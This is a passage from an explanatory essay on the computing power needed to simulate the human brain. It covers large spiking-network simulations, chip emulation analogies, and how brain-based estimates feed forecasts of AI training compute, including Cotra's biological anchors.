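The network planned for JUPITER may also be smaller than a human cortex. Golosio and colleagues equate 3.5 × 10^13 synapses with about 10% of those in the cortex, which implies a total of about 3.5 × 10^14. By that count, the planned network would have less than a third of the cortex's synapses.

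Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had shown that a network matching the cortex could be scaled up and run on JUPITER. The team's paper supports only the weaker claim that such a network should fit. As of October 2026, no one seems to have reported completing a run of that size.

### Storing the synapses

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are memory capacity and the speed of the connections between processors, rather than arithmetic. CerebroSim's design shows why these limits arise and what programmers can do about them.

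For every synapse, a program has to store which neuron it affects, how strongly, and after what delay. At 14 bytes per synapse, as in the 2019 cortex model, 10^14 synapses take up 1.4 petabytes. Each process also needs an index for finding a neuron's synapses. The simplest kind, like the tables in the 2013 run, has one entry for every neuron in the network. With 8 bytes per entry, an index for 86 billion neurons takes up 688 gigabytes. That is more than the 576 gigabytes of memory in a LineShine node, which runs 16 processes that would each need such an index.

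A typical neuron has no targets in most processes, so most of the entries would be empty. CerebroSim therefore keeps an entry only when a neuron has a target in that process. In a test on 144 nodes with 0.78% of the brain's regions, this cut memory use by 35%.

A program can save more memory by not storing the synapses at all. If it chose them with a random number generator, it can produce the same synapses again by restarting the generator from the same number, called a seed. When a spike arrives, the program regenerates the synapses of the neuron that fired, applies their effects and discards them. Izhikevich's 2005 program also regenerated its network. In CerebroSim's 144-node test, the method lowered memory use to 21.8%, with little effect on running time.

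Regenerating the wiring from a seed saves scarce memory by using more arithmetic, which is plentiful, but it works only for random wiring that never changes. A seed cannot reproduce a wiring diagram measured in a real brain. It also cannot reproduce synaptic strengths that have changed through learning, so the program would have to store at least those changes.

It is unclear how much the full CerebroSim run relied on this method, because Feng and colleagues report the saving only for the smaller test. The whole-brain network needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 2.7 petabytes of memory. That is about 27 bytes per synapse, enough to store every synapse in the ordinary way.

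### Sending tiny messages

Messages that report spikes are very short because they only need to identify which neuron fired and when, but computer networks are built for longer messages. In CerebroSim, the average message is 357 bytes, whereas a link comes close to its full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent separately, messages this short would use about 4% of the link's capacity. Each process also has to send messages to about 19,000 others on average, out of almost 295,000.

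Standard communication functions handle this badly. Many simulators use them to send every spike to every process, as NEST did in 2013. In CerebroSim, a process instead bundles all the spikes going in the same direction and sends them to an intermediate process, which sorts them, combines them with others and passes them on.

The program also uses the time signals take to travel in the brain. On average, a spike in the model takes effect 76 time steps after the neuron fires. CerebroSim sends urgent spikes immediately and the others when the network has spare capacity, while the processors continue calculating. Together, these changes made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than a version with standard functions.

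Another remedy is to place neurons that often communicate with each other on the same processor. The simulation on K did this by dividing a sheet of neurons with short connections into tiles. Lu and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this for wiring based on brain scans, in which some regions have far more connections than others. Their simulation still ran much faster when they replaced this wiring with an artificial pattern that joined each small region to only two neighbors.

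Communication between nodes tends to become more of a problem as machines grow. When Yamaura and colleagues enlarged their cerebellum model to run on 82,944 nodes of the K computer instead of 40,000, keeping the work per node the same, the time spent calculating neurons and synapses hardly changed, but communication time rose from 48 seconds to 202. New hardware may not help much. Before Fugaku replaced K, Igarashi and colleagues expected each Fugaku node to have about 20 times the computing speed and 10 times the memory bandwidth of a K node, but only twice the network bandwidth.

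### Finding the data in memory

When a spike reaches the right process, the program looks up the synapses of the neuron that fired and adds each synapse's effect to its target neuron. The synapses are usually stored side by side in memory, but their targets are scattered, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data, as it did in 2013. In the cortex model on K, synapses took 62% of the computing time, communication 27% and neurons 10%.

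Modern nodes have hundreds of cores, and two of them may add to the same neuron's input at the same moment, in which case one of the additions can be lost. The usual protection is a lock, which makes one core wait until the other has finished. CerebroSim instead assigns each neuron to one thread, the sequence of instructions that one core carries out, and only that thread can change the neuron. Each thread has to search all the incoming spikes for those meant for its neurons, but it never waits for a lock.

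The program also keeps the synapses and their index in the node's fastest memory, and fetches the next synapse while processing the current one. Fetching several synapses ahead made the program slower, because few neurons fire in any one time step and much of the extra data was never needed.

### How much of LineShine CerebroSim used

Feng and colleagues report a sustained performance of 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Each of the 18,432 nodes has a peak of about 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s:

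18,432 × 120.6 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s

24.44 × 10^15 ÷ (2.2 × 10^18) ≈ 1.1%

The simulation thus used about 1% of its nodes' peak speed, even after the improvements described above. This is normal for spiking networks. In the Digital Brain, the most intensive calculation the researchers measured reached about 0.15 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than 2% of the graphics processor's peak of 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

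CerebroSim's reported use of its machine's capacity is about 200 times the figure for the 2013 run on K, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2013 figure, about 1/19,000 of the arithmetic K could have done, counts only the operations the model strictly required, whereas Feng and colleagues report the rate for the whole program.

Feng and colleagues do not report a slowdown for the whole-brain run, and readers cannot calculate one because the paper does not say how much brain activity the run covered. Its main phase took about 2,900 seconds of computing, so the slowdown would be about 2,900 if that phase simulated one second of activity and about 290 if it simulated ten. The slowdown would also depend on the number of nodes used, since going from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes made the simulation about 3.8 times faster.

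The gap remains even at the sustained performance of 24.44 petaFLOP/s, which is about 12 times the middle estimate worked out earlier for a spiking model of the whole brain (2 × 10^15 FLOP/s). If CerebroSim needed only the estimated amount, it would have run about 12 times faster than real time, which Feng and colleagues do not claim. The program presumably does a lot of arithmetic that the estimate leaves out, such as producing random background activity.

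Feng and colleagues left synaptic learning out of CerebroSim because they considered the biological evidence too weak to set its parameters for a whole brain. Adding it would require more arithmetic, and also more memory because the simulation could no longer regenerate its synapses from seeds alone.

### What neuromorphic hardware changes

Much of the delay in these simulations comes from moving data between memory and processors. Neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates some features of the nervous system, place a small amount of memory beside each group of artificial neurons and send spikes between groups as short messages. Fetching a synapse's strength then takes less time and energy, and a group that receives no spikes does little computation. Lu and colleagues give SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS, IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi as examples, and describe the goal as simulating spiking networks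 in real time with as little power as the brain uses.

On some of these machines, FLOP/s is no longer a useful measure. BrainScaleS represents neurons with analog circuits whose voltages physically follow the neuron's equation, so the machine does not calculate them step by step. SpiNNaker, by contrast, runs software on large numbers of small conventional processors. A neuromorphic machine might run a model in real time with far fewer FLOP/s than an ordinary computer needs, but this would not lower the estimate for the ordinary computer. Such machines are often less flexible, because a neuron built into a circuit is harder to replace with a different model.

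Neuromorphic hardware has to store every synapse. Compass, the program IBM used for its 2012 runs, simulates TrueNorth chips on an ordinary supercomputer. In the run with 65 billion neurons, it simulated 256 million of the chip's cores, each with about 250 neurons and 62,500 synapses. At that density, 10^14 synapses would take 1.6 billion cores. Each neuron also had only about 250 synapses, far fewer than most neurons in the cortex. IBM's run with 530 billion neurons had six times as many as a human brain, but these were also TrueNorth neurons.

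### Simulations the size of a brain

Researchers have compared few of these large networks with real brains, and only in limited ways. In the cortex model on K, neurons fired about four times per second on average, which fits a resting cortex, but the activity was very uneven. The firing rates that Igarashi and colleagues list for each type of neuron show that inhibitory cells produced more than 99% of the spikes. The excitatory cells, about three quarters of the network, fired on average once every 40 seconds.

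The cerebellum model passed a more demanding test, in which Yamaura and colleagues gave it signals like those that reach the cerebellum when the whole visual scene moves slowly and the eyes follow. Its Purkinje cells, which carry signals out of the cerebellar cortex, varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within the range seen in rabbits, cats, monkeys and mice. At rest, most cell types fired at rates similar to those in rodents, but Golgi cells fired at 0.1 spikes per second instead of 2 to 25. The model could not learn, so it could not show how the cerebellum adjusts the eye movement with practice, which is one of the cerebellum's main functions.

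Only the Digital Brain was fitted to recordings from a person. Lu and colleagues adjusted the strengths of its synapses until the simulated blood-oxygen signal followed the signal from a brain scanner. They first did this in a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then used the results to set the strengths in the full one. In a visual task, the simulated signal correlated with the real one at more than 0.65. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of something new, because the researchers had tuned the model to such signals. The scanner combines the activity of a whole block of tissue, and each cortical block in the model contains about 800,000 neurons, so many different patterns of spikes could produce the same signal.

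CerebroSim has less evidence behind it. Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of the network and describe the epileptic one as less stable. They do not compare either version with recordings. They acknowledge that data on single neurons are scarce and that the output of spiking models does not yet match brain scans well.

Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex helped develop the method of regenerating synapses on graphics processors. In a *New Scientist* interview quoted by Tangermann, he said that researchers may be able to build simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain." Building a simulation of that size requires enough memory and fast connections between processors, while simulating a particular brain also requires knowing which of its neurons connect and how strongly. In the Digital Brain and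 CerebroSim, the rough connections between regions came from scans, but the connections between individual neurons came from a random number generator.

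## From the cost of a simulation to the computing power intelligence needs

People often use the computing power needed to simulate a human brain as an estimate of what artificial intelligence will need. They reason that the brain is generally intelligent, so if simulating it takes a certain number of FLOP/s, general intelligence takes that number too. General intelligence here means the ability to do the whole range of mental work that people do, from writing software to reviewing a scientific paper.

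If a simulation running at 10^17 FLOP/s does everything a brain does, then 10^17 FLOP/s is enough computing power for general intelligence. It may not be necessary, because another program might need far less, so machines could match people without being able to simulate every dendrite. Machines that reach 10^17 FLOP/s won't necessarily match people right away, because they also need a suitable program.

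### Simulating a chip and running its programs

Simulating how a machine works usually takes much more computation than doing the machine's job. Programmers have done both for the MOS 6502, the 1970s processor that Carlsmith used as an example, so the difference can be measured.

A group called Visual6502 photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring. The resulting simulation tracks 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, and generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second (Jonas and Kording, 2017, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*). It is accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong* and other early video games.

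Wojtowicz (2015), in *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*, describes the calculations such a program makes. Whenever the chip's clock signal switches, the program finds which wires are connected through transistors that are on, and calculates the voltage of each connected group. The new voltages turn other transistors on or off, so the program repeats the calculation until nothing changes, which takes 10 to 18 rounds. The clock switches twice per cycle, and even the simplest instruction on the 6502 takes two cycles.

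An emulator translates each 6502 instruction, such as an addition, into one or a few instructions for a modern processor, without simulating the transistors. Evans's *beebjit* describes an emulator of this kind for the BBC Micro, a British home computer of the 1980s. The table compares its speed with the speeds of several transistor simulations. The figure for the earliest simulation comes from NESdev Wiki's *6502*, a page on the project's history. The figure for the fastest comes from Steil's *perfect6502*, which describes his own program.

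| Program | What it imitates | Clock speed reached |
|---|---|---|
| The real chip | — | 1 to 2 MHz |
| Web browser version, 2010 | Transistors | about 1 Hz |
| Wojtowicz, 2015 | Transistors | 3.2 to 3.5 kHz |
| Steil, 2020 | Transistors | about 33 kHz |
| Evans | Instructions | about 3 GHz in a typical game, over 10 GHz in some tests |

The emulator runs a game about 90,000 times faster than the best transistor simulation. The two speeds come from different computers, but both are modern PCs, so most of the difference comes from the method. A 1 MHz processor is enough to run *Donkey Kong* at full speed, but someone who knew only the transistor simulation would conclude that it takes a computer 30 times as fast as a high-end PC of 2020.

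The computing power the simulation needs isn't fixed either. Wojtowicz made his program three to four times faster by reorganizing its code, without changing the simulated chip. Hardware matters even more. One engineer converted the 6502's wiring into a design for an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and it ran at the original speed of 1 MHz. An ordinary computer simulating the same design reached only about 4 kHz, according to NESdev Wiki.

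Copying a system perfectly can also take much more computing power than copying it well enough to use. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console with a processor that ran at about 3 MHz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 MHz could emulate the console well enough for people to play its games. A programmer who later tried to emulate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3 GHz machine, which had 120 times the clock speed of those PCs.

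Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies the same reasoning to the brain. He guesses that a program using the brain's learning methods directly would need perhaps 100 times less computation than a simulation of the neurons that carry them out, but he says he has no justification for that number. The ratio of 90,000 for the 6502 is no better a guide, because engineers designed the chip so that a program depends only on whether each transistor is on or off, and nobody knows whether the brain's details can be ignored in the same way. The possible reduction in computation also depends on how detailed the simulation is. A brain model that uses one addition per spike already leaves out most of the biology, so its computation could be reduced much less than that of a model with ion channels and dendrites.

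Finding the shortcut requires knowing what the mechanism does. Programmers can write a 6502 emulator because they know the chip's instructions. Jonas and Kording tried to work out how the chip functions from data alone, using methods that neuroscientists apply to brains. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 stopped none. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but they were not specialized for it. They carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition. Although the researchers had complete data, their analysis did not produce the description of a processor that engineering students learn. Data on the brain are far less complete, so a program that needs less computing power may be possible long before anyone knows how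 to write it.

### The brain as an upper bound

If the brain's computation is enough for general intelligence, it sets an upper bound on the minimum computing power needed. Byrnes writes that everyone agrees on this, but that some expect AI to become far more efficient than the brain and others expect it to remain much less efficient for a long time. The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's computation. For example, a figure based on one addition per spike is an upper bound only if a model that simple can do what the brain does.

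Byrnes puts the bound at about 10^14 FLOP/s. He adopts Carlsmith's mechanistic method but prefers values near its lower end, with 10^14 synapses, 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving per second and 1 FLOP per spike. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card on sale when he wrote, can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He gives a 75% probability that one PC with this card could run, at human speed, an AGI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. This probability applies only to running the AGI, and he assumes that researchers have widely known how to build one for three years and have had time to make it efficient.

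The system's knowledge also has to fit in memory. Byrnes bases his estimate on GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and would still contain 100 times as much vocabulary and general knowledge as any person has. That makes about 1 gigabyte for one person's knowledge. Assuming this knowledge takes up roughly a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes, or about 0.001 bits for each of 10^14 synapses.

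After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. The higher limit weakens the case for a single card more than he acknowledges. The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times per second, but 100 gigabytes only 10 times. Its own memory holds only 24 gigabytes. Byrnes kept his probability at 75%, partly because he thinks most of what a person knows is inactive at any given moment.

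Jacob Cannell, who has made his own AI forecasts from comparisons with the brain, raised a different objection in the comments. The card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers with few or no zeros. Each neuron connects to few of the others, so a table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. Cannell estimates that the full table would have 10^15 entries, and that updating it 100 times per second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. A program could skip the zeros, but it would then have to fetch about 10^14 bytes per second from memory, 100 times what the card can deliver. He concludes that a brain-sized network would need about 100 such cards.

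Cannell thought compressing the network would not help, because a compact network takes more arithmetic to use. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 is compact and still seems to use less computation than the brain. If the cortex does 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it handles language and general ideas, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, then one thought uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that a comparable step of GPT-3, including an adjustment of its parameters, uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. Cannell counted 8 × 10^11 FLOP for the same step. He also thought the brain might do only 10^13 FLOP/s, in which case a thought uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP, less than his figure for GPT-3. These numbers are too uncertain to settle the dispute, and the comparison assumes that a step of GPT-3 is worth as much as a human thought.

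Even if Cannell is right, 100 gaming cards is modest hardware compared with a supercomputer. Byrnes thinks that if his estimate is too low by much more, a factor of 1,000 or above, the most likely reason is that researchers never discover some principle that makes the brain efficient. They might still reach human-level AI without it by building a much larger system.

### Yudkowsky's much lower figure

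Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that general intelligence may need very little computing power. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, a 1982 Intel processor. He would not be surprised if human programmers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years. A 1995 home computer could carry out roughly 10^8 instructions per second. Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is about ten million times higher.

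Byrnes knows of no written argument for these claims. The best support for them comes from tasks that proved much easier for computers than people expected. Paul Christiano said in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than a human. Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible, since a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably play at that level, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Evolution did not shape the human brain for chess, programming or physics, so the brain may be almost as inefficient at programming and physics as it is at chess. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

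Algorithms also improve quickly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose question Yudkowsky was answering, had cited a 44-fold improvement in efficiency over seven years. But that figure is for the computation needed to train image classifiers, and it does not show how much efficiency could improve for a system that has to do everything a person does.

One objection to the 286 is that it is too slow to process vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and ten readings per second from each would produce 10^7 numbers per second. A 286 ran at around 10 MHz and needed at least two clock cycles per instruction, so it could not perform even one operation on each number. This objection is not decisive, because blind people have general intelligence and a machine could reason without processing detailed images.

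Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for so little stored knowledge. Thomas Landauer estimated that a person learns 1.5 × 10^9 bits in a lifetime, or about 190 megabytes. That is one of the lowest published estimates, but it is still about twelve times what the 286 could hold. The 1995 computer's hard disk could store several hundred megabytes, which partly solves the problem, although reading from the disk would be slow. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules and board fit into very little memory.

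Yudkowsky's claim about the 286 also concerns a program that only a superintelligence could write. Carlsmith distinguishes the FLOP/s the best possible program would need from the FLOP/s needed by a program people could find through engineering and training. The best possible program might run on a very old computer even if every program people can find in the next few decades needs a data center. Planning for those decades requires an estimate for the programs people can find, and the argument from chess is of little use in making one.

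### Whether evolution is hard to beat

Other people expect engineered systems to keep needing more computation than the brain for a long time. Evolution has been refining nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and because brains use so much energy, natural selection has strongly favored less wasteful ones. Evolution has also shaped how people learn. On this view, a baby's brain is like a learning program tuned over millions of lifetimes, and programmers would have to rediscover that tuning or make up for it with extra computation.

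Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain's methods for at least some tasks to be close to the most efficient possible and to use most of the brain's resources. If so, those tasks require nearly as much computation as the brain performs, and a less refined program would need more. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

This view concerns how well people will do in practice. It is compatible with the upper bound, since a program could in principle copy the brain's methods. Byrnes replies that the brain's inherited design is probably simple enough for a small team to reproduce by trial and error, because it consists mostly of the network's overall layout and the settings of its learning rules. That is his judgment of the neuroscience, and researchers have not tested it by building such a system.

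A stronger reply is that the brain is built from cells, so a design that is efficient for it may be wasteful on a chip. Signals travel far more slowly along nerve fibers than in electronics. Byrnes thinks the entire cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is a way of coping with this delay. If he is right, a computer could skip most of the cerebellum's work. He also points out that much of a neuron's energy goes into transmitting spikes, which involves no calculation. Leaving out abilities that an AI might not need, such as smell, would reduce the computation by only about another factor of two.

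The brain's low energy use does not rule out AI on less efficient hardware either. A computer that needed 1,000 times as much power as the brain for the same work would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 per hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Byrnes notes that this is far below the minimum wage where he lives.

These replies concern what engineers could eventually achieve, and the first successful systems may be much less efficient. When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had estimated the computing power that a human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration. Their median estimate was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his bound. He suspects that some of them assumed algorithms would not improve in important ways. But he accepts that Metaculus set a lower standard for human-level AI than he does, and that a huge language model might meet that lower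 standard by brute force.

### Hardware without the right program

A computer can have plenty of FLOP/s and show no intelligence. CerebroSim is as large as a human brain, but its neurons are connected randomly and it performs no task. Knowing the real wiring is not enough either. Simulating the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* with Hodgkin-Huxley models would take about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, so a single V100 is more than 200,000 times as fast as needed. Yet in 2020, 34 years after researchers mapped the worm's connections, Carlsmith found no faithful simulation of it.

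Carlsmith therefore does not treat his estimates as a forecast. Computers could already perform 10^15 FLOP/s, which he thought would probably be enough, but he writes that even if his best guesses are correct, it does not follow that AI systems will soon be as capable as the brain.

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human-level system help show whether hardware is an obstacle to building one, even if they leave out the hardest part of the problem, the software. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the fastest supercomputers have been fast enough since 2008, and a lack of FLOP/s for running a human-level system cannot explain why nobody had built one by 2020. If 10^21 FLOP/s were necessary, hardware would have been an obstacle however good the software was. The estimates are also somewhat relevant to the software, because developers now create it largely by training, which also uses computing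 power.

### The running cost of a language model

Language models show how much computation some kinds of mental work take, without any assumptions about neurons. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and those are called the active parameters. Suppose that a model has 50 billion of them:

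5 × 10^10 parameters × 2 FLOP = 10^11 FLOP per token

10^11 FLOP × 100 tokens per second = 10^13 FLOP/s

The calculation leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. It also assumes a speed of 100 tokens per second. People speak two or three words per second, and at about 4 tokens per second the model would need only 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

The result, 10^13 FLOP/s, is at the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and one millionth of the 10^19 FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated for simulating a brain. Given adequate memory, 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to do any task that a model of this size can do at that speed. If the model can write a working program or summarize a report, those tasks don't require the computing power of a brain simulation.

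Running the model also requires large, fast memory. If each parameter takes up one byte, the processor has to read 50 gigabytes for every token, or 5,000 gigabytes per second. An RTX 4090 has about eight times the necessary FLOP/s, but it can read data at only about a fifth of the necessary speed, and its memory is too small to hold the parameters. The inactive parameters need storage too, because the model may use them for the next token. Companies reduce the amount of data read per token by producing text for many users at once, so that the processor can use each parameter several times after fetching it.

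The total computation a model uses for a piece of work depends on how many tokens it produces, so a rate in FLOP/s is not enough to calculate it. A system may write long passages of intermediate reasoning, try several approaches or run many copies of the model. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in an eight-hour working day, as much as this model uses to produce 290 million tokens. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the equivalent is only 2.9 million tokens. Whether the model does a day's work with less computation than a person may therefore depend on which brain estimate is right.

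None of this shows that general intelligence needs only 10^13 FLOP/s. Language may be like chess, a task that seems to require the whole mind but takes only a small part of its computing power. The calculation is also impossible for the most capable models, because companies do not publish the models' sizes. A model with a trillion active parameters would need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second, and 50 copies working together would need 10^16. Outsiders cannot tell whether a leading system uses more or less than this.

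Even if the sizes were public, people would disagree about what they showed, because they disagree about whether any current model is generally intelligent. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model might fail because it is too small or because it lacks something that more computing power would not provide. Byrnes favored the second explanation in 2023, when he wrote that people were better than AI mainly at working out how to do unfamiliar tasks. He regards learning during use as essential to AGI, while Cannell puts more weight on the size of the network. Both were comparing the brain with GPT-3, which is far less capable than the models of 2026.

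If researchers agreed that a model of known size could do the full range of human mental work, the computation needed to run it would be a firmer upper bound on what intelligence requires than any estimate from the brain. They could calculate it from the number of active parameters and the number of tokens used, without having to decide how many operations to count for each synapse or dendrite.

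## Using a brain estimate to forecast training compute

To predict when AI will match human abilities, forecasters also need to know how much computation it takes to train such a system. One way to estimate this is to multiply the brain's rate by the time a person spends learning. With Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, the result is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

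The ends of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, give lifetime totals of 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The forecaster then estimates when a developer will be able to afford that much computation. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, a tenth of the lifetime figure of 10^24, so anyone who took that figure literally would have expected human-level AI within a few years.

In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared the training of an AI system with the brain in six different ways. She wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she defined it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

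### Cotra's anchors

Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020. The medians and weights below come from a 2022 summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Each weight is the credence she gave that anchor.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
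| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^37 | 20% |
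| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None | All the anchors are much too low | — | 10% |

Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10^28 FLOP, 10,000 times the simple product of 10^24. According to Epoch AI, her inputs gave about 10^27, but she settled on 10^28 because the lower figure seemed far too low. Engineered devices usually perform worse than their natural counterparts, and 10^27 also made it quite likely that a system trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, would be transformative. In *Open Thread 422*, the blogger Scott Alexander passed on a reader's point that Cotra had assumed an efficiency about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain's. That penalty, a factor of about 300, would explain most of the gap between 10^24 and 10^27 if she applied it here.

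The three neural-network anchors have 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra assumed a system that does about as much computation per second as a brain and has as many parameters as such a network typically would. Its training takes

FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

A second of experience is the time the system takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The number of data points comes from scaling laws, which are measured relations between a network's size and the data it needs. The seconds per data point, or effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network improved it. The result is immediate for a program that predicts the next word, but might take a year for one that learns to run a company.

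For example, training on 10^13 data points at 10^15 FLOP per second takes 10^28 FLOP if each data point lasts a second and 3 × 10^35 if each lasts a year. Cotra's medians do not match this calculation because she worked with ranges of values, but they also rise with the horizon, and the median for long horizons is 100,000 times the median for short ones. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

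The genome anchor has the same structure but far fewer parameters, about 750 million. It treats the genome as what evolution trained, and it assumes a long horizon because it takes years to find out how well an animal's genes work.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each did as much computation as a roundworm. If nervous systems are 600 million years old, or about 2 × 10^16 seconds, her median implies about 5,000 FLOP/s per worm. A Hodgkin-Huxley model of the worm needs 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which would raise the total to 8 × 10^45 FLOP. Published accounts of her figure differ by almost as much. Epoch AI gives 10^41, and Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10^45. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects to using the anchor as an upper limit because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate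 the environment in which the animals evolved.

### From FLOP to a date

Cotra then projected three trends to find out when a developer could afford the training:

- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending on a training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

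Together they give the growth of effective compute, which is the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Halving a cost every 2.5 years is an improvement of 1.32 times per year, and doubling spending every two years is growth of 1.41 times:

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 times per year

A rough calculation comes close to Cotra's result. The medium-horizon anchor, the middle one of those she weighted, is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or 3 × 10^11 times the training compute of GPT-3. If effective compute grows 2.5 times per year, it grows by that factor in about 29 years, reaching the anchor in 2049. Cotra's full model gives a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, with an 8% probability before 2030 and 78% before 2100.

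These are the probabilities that someone could afford the training. Cotra expected the probability of transformative AI actually arriving to be lower in the near future, when other obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and higher in the distant future, because researchers would probably have found a different method by then.

### If the brain estimate is off by a factor of 100

If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, the lifetime figure rises from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and at Cotra's rate of growth developers reach it five years later. The neural-network anchors are more sensitive to the brain estimate, because a higher estimate also means more parameters, and a network with more parameters needs more data. If the data grow in proportion to the parameters, the same 100-fold increase in the brain estimate raises the training requirement 10,000-fold.

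| Growth in effective compute | Delay if the requirement is 100 times higher | Delay if it is 10,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times per year (Cotra's trends) | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10.7 times per year (actual growth, according to Alexander) | 2 years | 4 years |

The delays are longer if spending has reached its limit. Better algorithms and falling prices alone multiply effective compute by about 1.7 per year, so a 100-fold increase takes eight years.

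A large error in the brain estimate therefore moves the date by years rather than generations, as long as growth continues. The growth rate matters more because it affects how long the entire increase in compute takes. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 per year, it increases by a factor of 3 × 10^11 in 11 years instead of 29, and the rough calculation above gives 2031 instead of 2049.

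### What training runs have used

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, three times as much as running the model, because the program also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

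6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, and the figure for Google's PaLM comes from Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report.

| Model | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Multiple of the lifetime figure (10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
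| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Developers first trained a model with more compute than the lifetime figure in 2022. Grok 4's training compute also exceeded the 10^26 FLOP that follows from the top of Carlsmith's range, yet few people would say that the model could do everything a 30-year-old can. A brain's lifetime computation is evidently not enough to train a general intelligence by the methods these developers used.

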